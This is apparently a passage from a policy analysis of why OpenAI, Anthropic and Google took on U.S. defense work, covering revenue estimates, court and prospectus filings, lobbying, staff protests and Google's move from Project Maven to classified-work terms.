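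These percentages also assume that the Pentagon spends the full amount. It committed about $2 million at signing to Anthropic, which was then taking in that much every six hours.

The arithmetic makes it very unlikely that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google signed because they needed this money to train models or stay in business. They could still have had a commercial motive, because a company may accept a small contract in the hope of larger ones, or for benefits that never appear as defense revenue.

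### What Anthropic told a court and its investors

To persuade a court that exclusion would harm it, Anthropic had to estimate the value of its government business in March 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes the filings. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He had expected all public-sector customers to bring in more than $500 million in annual revenue in 2026, and billions within five years.

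Harris and Cho put Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026 at $14 billion. The Pentagon work would have been about 1% of that, and the whole public sector less than 4%. But Ramasamy reported that annualized public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected the government to become a much more important customer.

Anthropic had a reason to make these estimates high, since it was asking the court to stop the harm. It had to be more careful in the prospectus for its share offering, because investors can sue over misleading statements. The prospectus put revenue from contracts with government agencies at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when the company's revenue was $4.6 billion, government agencies paid it less than $46 million.

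The court estimates and the prospectus can both be right. Civilian sales grew so quickly in 2026 that even $500 million from the public sector would have been only 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue by the autumn. The prospectus figure also seems to leave out defense contractors that buy Claude for their own work. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, told the court that Anthropic could lose between half and all of the revenue it gets from contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon.

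OpenAI has not published a comparable document. Observers expect its share offering in 2027, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish report based on CNBC's coverage.

### Access to the rest of the government

Defense work can help a company sell to civilian agencies because some of the security requirements overlap. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The approval covered sensitive unclassified work at civilian and military agencies. Two months later, Anthropic and the GSA announced that all three branches of government could get Claude Gov.

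The approval came a month before the Pentagon agreement, which weakens the idea that Anthropic took the agreement to gain this access. A company could also seek FedRAMP approval without selling to the armed forces. The stronger point is that once Anthropic had paid for security reviews and a government version of its model, each additional agency cost less to serve.

Developers gave up revenue to get these customers. In August 2025, OpenAI offered agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency for Gemini. Prices this low make commercial sense only if a company expects agencies to get used to its product and pay full price later. Ramasamy's forecast of billions within five years suggests that Anthropic expected this. But the offers were open to civilian agencies, so they are better evidence of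 a plan to sell to the whole government than of a special interest in defense.

Companies could also gain from sales through partners and contractors. One partner was using Claude at the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, under a contract worth several million dollars a year. After Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, the partner switched to a rival's model. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said this eliminated more than $100 million in expected future sales.

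The FDA case also helps explain why developers cared about keeping pace with each other. A rival with better access to government can take civilian customers too. Harris and Cho report that when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the GSA removed the company from its platform for trying AI models and from its list of approved suppliers. It restored Anthropic only after a judge blocked the order in March. But Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration, and a developer that had quietly stayed out of defense might not have lost civilian business.

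### Data centers and investors

Federal help with power, permits and chips could be worth much more to a developer than a Pentagon contract. Financial Express reports that by the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Saving 0.1% of that would be worth more than four times the most its Pentagon agreement could pay.

So a company might reasonably do defense work to earn goodwill from the officials who make these decisions, but there is little evidence that any company traded defense work for favorable treatment. Trump presented OpenAI's Stargate data-center project at the White House in January 2025, five months before the company signed its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had its enormous computing commitments despite being on the Pentagon's blacklist, but it warned investors that future export controls on chips "could limit where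 we or our partners are able to build data centers", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. A company with this much at stake has reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, whether through defense contracts or in other ways.

Investors may also have wanted developers to pursue government customers. They value a company partly on the sales they expect years from now, and a large, slow customer like the Pentagon can look attractive once growth elsewhere weakens. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 144% in the second, and that the company returned to an operating loss.

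But investors did not treat access to the Pentagon as essential. Rao had warned the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic still went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). The shares rose from their offer price of $83 to close at $97.17, then fell to about $87 before trading opened the next morning. That morning, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Newly listed shares often swing like this, so his remarks may have had little to do with the fall.

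Anthropic's shareholders would also have trouble forcing it to accept or refuse defense work. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

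### Staff and subscribers

The revenue from defense work was small enough that a modest loss of staff or customers could outweigh it. Google faced staff protests over Project Maven in 2018. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal for the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2025 was about $1.4 million per employee, so $100 million a year equaled the average revenue from about 70 employees. This comparison is crude because revenue doesn't fall by that average each time someone leaves, and losing a few leading researchers could cost a company far more.

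Consumers reacted quickly to the events of 27 February 2026. The next day, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Harris and Cho also cite reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

It is hard to put a dollar value on either reaction. OpenAI would lose $100 million in revenue if about 420,000 subscribers paying $20 a month left for a year, but most people who delete a free app don't have a paid subscription. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, but the download surge probably wasn't the main reason. The company attributed its growth to businesses adopting Claude and to new products such as its coding tool, according to The Tribune.

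### The price of falling out

Business customers were more nervous than consumers. Smith told the court that more than 100 of them had contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. One financial-technology company halved a $10 million contract, another customer paused a $15 million contract, and the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. Anthropic gained public sympathy by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it also lost some business.

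Anthropic gave customers and the court different impressions of how serious the designation was. On 5 March, Amodei assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Four days later, Anthropic claimed in its lawsuit that the government's actions had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" at near-term risk (Fortune, 2026). Rao thought the loss could reach billions of dollars in 2026.

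Part of the difference comes from the scope of the government's threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but the formal letter covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Rao was estimating what might happen if customers interpreted the restrictions as broadly as possible. The court blocked Hegseth's wider ban within a month, so nobody knows how many customers would have left under it.

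Even so, these estimates suggest that a company can lose more money by leaving defense work than by refusing it in the first place. Anthropic expected Pentagon contracts to bring in about $150 million a year, but when the relationship broke down, it feared losing many times that amount. A developer that had never supplied the Pentagon would probably have been a less obvious target, though the government could still have imposed the June 2026 export controls on it. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to shut down the company's products as a problem for its share offering.

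Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand additional protections in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Mint compares this with SpaceX's prospectus, which warned mainly that the company could lose government business if its relations with government agencies worsened. Anthropic sold very little to the government directly, but it was worried about the dispute's effect on its commercial customers.

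### What other AI firms thought of the Pentagon

Bowne concluded from his survey and interviews that AI firms in general found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. He identified 370 American firms whose AI products, such as image recognition, robotics and data analysis, might have military uses. Of these, 153 agreed to take part and 111 completed the survey. About half were early-stage start-ups and 11 were public companies.

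The survey had 73 questions. Respondents rated the importance of contract features such as speed, control over intellectual property and the chance to contribute to national security. They also rated their agreement with statements about the Pentagon, such as whether they trusted it to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with it using their technology for lethal purposes, and whether working with it might damage their business or image. Bowne then interviewed 15 of the respondents, most of them chief executives or other top managers. He chose people whose experience with defense work varied widely, from firms that had never considered it to one that had only defense customers.

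When Bowne asked respondents whether they would prefer a traditional contract to the more flexible kind that the Pentagon later used for OpenAI and Anthropic, 39% disagreed, 14% agreed and 47% had no opinion. He left this question out of his analysis because too many respondents seemed not to know the difference between the two.

The sample probably makes firms look keener on defense than they were. About 77% of the respondents had already carried out a Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from such contracts. Firms that disliked the military had little reason to answer a long survey about it. Bowne also worked for the Pentagon and told participants so. He thought this had almost certainly affected the results.

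The study still helps show when attitudes changed. Bowne had written about his interviews in a trade magazine by February 2021, so he apparently conducted them before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and well before ChatGPT's release. Many AI firms were already interested in Pentagon work while OpenAI prohibited all military use of its models. The large developers were joining a market that smaller firms had wanted to enter for years.

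### Why 2024?

The percentages for 2025 and 2026 understate how attractive defense work must have looked when the developers changed their rules. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS. A contract paying $100 million a year would have equaled about a quarter of its 2024 revenue. Nobody had offered Anthropic such a contract when it created its exceptions for government agencies in mid-2024, but that autumn Fortune counted Pentagon contracts for generative AI worth up to $60 million each, more than Anthropic had earned in all of 2023. The company could reasonably have expected the government to become one of its main customers, and that business came to look minor only because civilian sales later boomed.

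This makes commercial gain a plausible reason for Anthropic's timing, but a weaker explanation for OpenAI's. In January 2024, OpenAI was already earning far more through ChatGPT than Anthropic was earning, and the only military project it named was its cybersecurity work with DARPA. If the need for revenue had determined the order in which the companies loosened their rules, Anthropic should have moved first, though it had less to change because it had never banned military use as such. Google needed the money least and was the last of the three to loosen its rules, which is consistent with the revenue explanation.

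A wish for more revenue also can't explain a change by itself, because companies always have it, and Google still backed away from Project Maven in 2018. Either the expected gains had grown by 2024 or the expected drawbacks had shrunk. The gains had certainly grown, since ChatGPT had shown officials what they might buy, and cloud companies with secure systems could deliver it. It is harder to show that the drawbacks had shrunk. Companies seem to have worried less about losing staff over military work than Google had in 2018, and talk of China or the war in Ukraine may have been part of the reason. Commercial gain better explains why developers wanted government customers than why they no longer expected their employees to stop them.

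## Political pressure, lobbying and the hiring of officials

AI developers depend heavily on federal decisions about power, chips and regulation, so political pressure might lead a company to take on defense work, either to please an administration or because it fears one. A company might also invoke national security to lobby the government for something else, such as relief from state laws.

### What changed in January 2025

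On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI official policy and called for an action plan, according to *Request for Information*, a summary by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, Trump's advisers described AI as a race that the United States had to win for both economic and military reasons. They wanted the country to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", in a passage that MeriTalk quotes. They also proposed a virtual testing ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

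AI companies had a lot to gain from the plan. Officials were to look for federal rules that hindered AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, and limit AI funding for states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome. But these benefits would go to the whole industry, so a developer did not have to supply the Pentagon to get them. The plan also came out nine days after the Pentagon signed the last of its four prototype agreements with developers.

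### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "ideologically neutral". It defines neutrality partly as not favoring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. New contracts must include these terms, and a developer that breaks them, fails to fix the problem and loses the contract must also pay for removing its model. Axios (2025) quotes Trump urging American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

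The order covers the armed forces, but Trump told his budget office to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. The order concerns a model's answers to users, for example about race or sex, and gives developers no direct reason to drop limits on weapons. But it showed that Trump would use government purchasing to influence how companies build their products. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly used contract terms to remove developers' limits on military use.

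A company could offend the administration and still win government business. The order's first example of bias is an unnamed model that changed the race of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. That matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in early 2024. Five months after the order, the Pentagon made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil.

### Did political favor decide who got contracts?

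If good relations with Trump had decided who got the 2025 prototype agreements, the four companies should have fared differently:

- OpenAI had launched its Stargate data-center project at the White House in January.
- Google was fighting an antitrust case that Trump's Justice Department had chosen to continue.
- Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, had fallen out with Trump in public only five weeks before his company's award.
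- Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that many Republicans wanted.

All four developers got agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. These awards suggest that in mid-2025 the Pentagon mainly wanted access to every leading American model, though political favor may have mattered in ways the ceilings don't show.

Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan in July, writing that many of the recommendations reflected its own advice, but it still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. Its relations with the White House then got worse. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and one of the plan's three signatories, publicly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Other officials complained about the company's limits on domestic surveillance.

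Dario Amodei answered Sacks's attack with a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI. In it, he cited the company's Pentagon agreement and its work on classified networks. Defense work had become useful as proof of patriotism, which gives a developer a political reason to keep a defense contract. But Anthropic had been supplying the military for more than a year before the attack. Sacks's main complaint was also about regulation, so more military work would not have settled it.

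### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The White House invited comments before writing the plan, with a deadline of 15 March 2025, and later published more than 10,000 of them (White House, 2025). In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) noted that the biggest AI companies didn't all want the same things. The submissions by OpenAI (signed by Lehane, 2025), Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) and Anthropic (2025) support this.

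| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal security partnership | Override state laws on frontier models | No request among its national-security proposals |
| Chip exports | Put more countries in the most trusted group and remove limits on how much computing power they can buy | Avoid burdening American cloud companies | Tighten controls, including on a chip designed for sale to China |
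| Safety tests | Voluntary | Voluntary | Build up the government's ability to test, then make tests compulsory if they reveal critical risks |
| Government use of AI | Faster security approvals; custom models trained on classified data | Simpler purchasing and several suppliers; keep existing limits on AI in national security | Faster defense purchasing; AI help for every federal employee who works with text, images, audio or video |

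OpenAI made the most direct use of security arguments against regulation. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that such laws could "undermine our national security", partly because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed an exchange:

1. A developer voluntarily works with the federal government, which can test models at its own secure sites.
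2. The government shares secret intelligence about threats.
3. The developer gets "glide paths" to government contracts, including national-security projects.
4. It also gets protection from liability, including from state rules on the safety of frontier models.

The last step would need an act of Congress. In this proposal, OpenAI wanted the government to offer defense contracts as a reward. It also asked for faster clearances and more use of the flexible type of agreement that the Pentagon signed with it three months later. The request may have had little effect on that signing, because the Pentagon was already moving toward such agreements, a shift that OpenAI praised.

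OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright while defending itself against lawsuits from The New York Times and other publishers over its training data. It told the White House that the right to train on copyrighted work was "a matter of national security", and that America would lose the AI race to China without that right.

### Checking the charge of "regulation sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, draws on these submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that companies and governments use the race with China to justify what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win.

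The charge fits OpenAI well, although Abiri misquotes one word of its proposal, and it fits Google fairly well. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and said a single federal framework would protect national security. But it mentioned China only in a passage about patents. It also asked the government to keep its rules on risky uses of AI in national security. It seems to have meant the framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum, so it was asking for less regulation of its models but not for fewer limits on how agencies used them.

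The charge fits Anthropic much less well. Abiri quotes the company urging the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", and treats this as a plea for regulatory relief. In the original, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies". Anthropic wanted agencies to be able to adopt AI faster, which would have helped its sales but not exempted it from safety rules. In the same document, it wrote that developers like itself should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

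Abiri is therefore right that all three companies used security language, but they did not all use it against regulation. All three cited security when they discussed chip exports, but they disagreed about what it required, and each reached a conclusion that suited its business or at least did it no obvious harm. Google sells cloud computing around the world and worried about burdens on cloud companies. OpenAI was looking for partners abroad and wanted to open more markets. Anthropic wanted to slow Chinese developers, who compete with it.

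### When the company is the one making the argument

In March 2025, OpenAI used national-security framing to ask for exemption from state laws, access to training data and government contracts, all of which it already wanted. The idea that the framing drew developers into defense work assumes instead that the framing came first and changed what companies wanted. In securitization theory's terms, OpenAI was the speaker, the government was the audience, and the exceptional measure was relief from ordinary law.

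Technology companies used the national-security argument long before they had models to sell to the Pentagon. In 2018, the year Google employees protested against Project Maven, Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri. In 2023, the industry's main trade group told senators that excessive regulation would give authoritarian nations an advantage. AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Google planned to use national security to argue against its breakup.

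The March submissions are poor evidence that the companies believed the arguments they made, because the companies were repeating the administration's own words. OpenAI opened its letter with a quotation from Trump's January order, and Google quoted Vice President Vance. A company can still believe an argument that it uses for its own ends.

Lobbying could also have led to defense work. A company that tells officials its technology is vital to the nation will have trouble convincing them if it refuses to supply the armed forces. Military contracts make the claim more credible, as Amodei's answer to Sacks suggests. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was listing federal agencies' adoption of frontier AI as one way to protect national security, which made selling to the government part of the argument. But no public document shows a developer signing a defense contract to lobby more effectively.

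The national-security argument can also limit the company that makes it. In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". Officials who accept that description have a reason to object when a private company decides how they may use the technology.

### Officials in the companies, executives in uniform

People also moved between the developers and the government.

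| Date | Move | What the company had already done |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA until that February, joins OpenAI's board | Deleted its ban on military use five months earlier |
| 2025 | Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, start working with Anthropic | Begun supplying classified networks in 2024 |
| June 2025 | Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta become part-time officers in the Army Reserve, along with an executive from Palantir and a former OpenAI research chief | Opened their models to defense uses in 2024 |
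| August 2025 | Anthropic sets up an advisory council that includes former senators and former defense and intelligence officials | Signed its Pentagon agreement six weeks earlier |

All of these appointments came after the company's first steps toward defense work, so they can't explain those steps. An appointment would be good evidence of a cause if the person had argued for defense work inside the company before it changed course. The appointments do show that the companies expected to deal with security agencies for a long time, and may have made later deals easier.

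Some appointments also had other purposes. OpenAI put Nakasone on its safety and security committee and said he would help it defend against cyberattacks. A developer with no military sales would still need to protect its models from foreign spies.

The Army commissioned Weil three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement. The agreement came from a competition that must have started earlier, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. His commission is better evidence that social norms had changed. In 2018, a senior manager at a leading AI company would probably have faced a staff revolt for joining the Army.

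Hiring former officials can also backfire. Anthropic's links to Biden's White House became one of the Trump camp's complaints about the company. The officials' knowledge of export controls and security policy explains the hires better than a desire for influence with the current administration alone, since former Biden officials would have been an odd choice for that purpose.

People moved from industry into government too. Michael Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan as Trump's science adviser, had been a manager at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. Sacks was a venture investor. Both already knew the industry's case against regulation, so the companies may not have needed to persuade them much.

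### Before and after the change of president

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all began allowing defense or intelligence uses of their models while Biden was president. The dates make it unlikely that preparing for Trump's return was their main reason. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use five days before the first vote in the 2024 Republican primaries. Meta announced its change the day before the general election, and Anthropic announced its Palantir partnership two days after it. OpenAI's deal with Anduril came four weeks after the election, so the result could have influenced it.

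The companies' turn against regulation also started under Biden. AI Now points out that Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was "essential" but was opposing a California safety bill by August 2024. Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill because they feared it would hurt innovation in California.

The political test for models, the public attacks on a particular developer, and the idea that a supplier's own limits were a form of disloyalty all began under Trump. The Pentagon also bought on a larger scale. These changes may explain why companies went further in 2025 and 2026, and why they found it harder to refuse. Among the established developers, only Google changed its rules after Trump took office, dropping its weapons pledge fifteen days later, on 4 February 2025.

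## Google from Project Maven to the end of its weapons pledge

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, more than three years after it began returning to defense work. That return started before ChatGPT existed and before Washington paid much attention to catastrophic risks from AI, so Google's history helps show how far a developer might have gone without the arguments that became common later.

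### Project Maven and the staff protest

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied open-source machine-learning software and help from its engineers. The system was meant to work roughly like this:

1. A drone films an area.
2. Software finds objects such as vehicles and people in the video and labels them.
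3. An analyst checks the labels and decides what matters.
4. Officers may combine the result with other intelligence when they decide whom to watch or attack.

Google worked on the second step, the analysis. It could reasonably deny that it was building a weapon, but its employees also had grounds to say it was helping the military choose targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of "targeting workflows".

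In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures. Some employees resigned in May; accounts of how many range from "several" to "dozens". Outside researchers published an open letter against giving the Pentagon deep-learning technology and engineering expertise, and other technology workers started a petition that also targeted IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune (2018). Chatham House writes that Google employees staged a walkout over Maven, but the reports from 2018 describe a petition and resignations.

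CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google announced it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles days later. The protest changed what Google did, but Palantir took over the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program.

Rivalry with China was already part of the Pentagon's case for AI in 2016, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said the United States needed a technological advantage that China and Russia could not easily copy. Google still left Maven two years later. If the argument helped bring Google back to defense work, something else must also have changed.

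### What Google ruled out in June 2018

In its principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
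- technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google never banned all military work, whereas OpenAI did until 2024. Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and to look for more such work.

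These rules may not have excluded Maven. The main purpose of labeling video is to save analysts' time, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how soon a strike follows. Google didn't have to settle the question, because it was already letting the contract expire.

Google also said it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. By that test, renting an army the same servers that other customers use is less of a problem than having Google's engineers train a model on drone footage for it. Cloud computing was therefore the easiest way for Google to return to defense work.

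### Back through the cloud

Google also stayed out of the Pentagon's cloud business at first. In October 2018, it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a single cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. The missing certifications suggest that Google might well have lost anyway, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

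The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021 and decided to divide the work among several companies. By that November, Google was openly pursuing a share. In June 2022, it set up Google Public Sector, a subsidiary that sells to American government agencies. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The four companies compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion, so none is guaranteed a share.

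These dates rule out several explanations for Google's return to defense work. Google was pursuing the contract three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Pentagon awarded the contract about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the main public warnings about extinction from AI came later, in 2023. Google also didn't need to change its principles to sell cloud services.

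Government demand and commercial gain explain Google's return to defense work much better than national-security framing does. The Pentagon wanted more than one supplier, and Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud market. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* describes Google as rebuilding its defense business in competition with those two. Executives may also have believed that they should help their country, but they would have had a good business reason to bid even without that belief.

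Google's work for Israel also fits the commercial explanation. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Neither China's progress in AI nor the war in Ukraine gives an American company much reason to take such a contract.

Google has maintained that it did not intend Nimbus for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a defense ministry can use a cloud service for ordinary administration, but outsiders can't check how Israel uses Nimbus.

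In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices over Nimbus, and the company dismissed dozens of them. البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), an Arabic report based on TIME's coverage, mentions the dismissals in its account of another protest at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. About 200 people there, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May opposing military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

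When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that nobody would use the company's technology for military purposes or surveillance. DeepMind also signed a 2018 pledge against helping to develop lethal autonomous weapons. By 2024, its models were available through Google's cloud, which had military customers. DeepMind staff signed a letter asking Google to cut off those customers and create an internal body to prevent future military use. Four employees said they had received no meaningful response by August.

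### What changed on 4 February 2025

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new principles in a blog post. The principles replaced the old list of objectives with three broad headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration) and removed the list of excluded uses.

| Subject | June 2018 | From 4 February 2025 |
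|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No AI whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Human oversight and due diligence to keep AI in line with widely accepted principles |
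| Weighing benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Much the same |
| Military customers | Cooperation in named areas, such as cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare | Not mentioned in the principles; the post supports work on national security |

Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that the principles still include human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights. However, they now describe how Google should manage whatever it builds, instead of prohibiting a kind of product as the old rule did. A targeting system that complies with the laws of war could satisfy the new principles, whereas under the old rule Google would have had to argue that such a system did not directly facilitate injury.

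One reason Hassabis and Manyika gave was that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Another was that governments and other organizations had published their own AI frameworks since 2018. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

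The argument about competition and democracies explains why Google deleted the rule on weapons. The spread of AI and the growth of other frameworks don't explain the deletion, though they are good reasons to update a seven-year-old document. Google therefore relied on the rivalry framing to justify its change much more than OpenAI had in January 2024.

It is less clear that the framing caused the change. Google had been selling to the Pentagon for more than two years under the old principles, and its main competitors had loosened their rules in 2024. A large company would normally need longer than Trump's first fifteen days in office to rewrite its principles, though Google could have started preparing after the election. Commercial competition, the new administration and a sincere belief in democratic leadership would all have encouraged the change, and no public document shows how much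 each mattered inside Google.

Removing the pledge had little effect on sales of office software, which the old principles already allowed, but it mattered more for agreements with broad military purposes. In July 2025, Google signed one of the Pentagon's four prototype agreements. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on these agreements through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Google could perhaps have signed its agreement under the old principles, but it would have had to judge whether each prototype directly helped to injure people. Employees who objected could also have cited the pledge as a written promise.

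According to a passage that AI Now Institute quotes, the agreements also required "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the developers would predict the dangers of future models. The Pentagon was thus paying companies partly for their knowledge of AI risk. This is one of the more direct links between that knowledge and defense work, but it appeared years after Google had returned to defense work.

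### From office work to classified networks

Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since the platform's launch, but ChatGPT and Grok joined only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform's 1.3 million early users were therefore presumably using Gemini. Google added AI agents for unclassified work in March 2026.

Google still turned down some military work after it dropped the pledge. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million program to develop technology for directing drone swarms by voice. Google cited a lack of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. If the review was the reason, Google kept a limit that it no longer promised in public, which would suggest that revenue was not its only concern.

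Google signed a deal on 27 April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google said it had amended its existing Pentagon contract. The deal gives the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to them.

Google and the Pentagon have not published the full terms. In July, Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about safeguards in its contracts with Google and seven other companies. According to press reports, the terms include the following:

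- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The two sides agree that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons (including the selection of targets), without appropriate human oversight and control.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

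Experts told Nolan that the second term places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished parts might undermine the guarantee. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google gave up that discretion.

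None of this shows that Gemini is choosing targets. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because the same terms could later apply to more capable systems.

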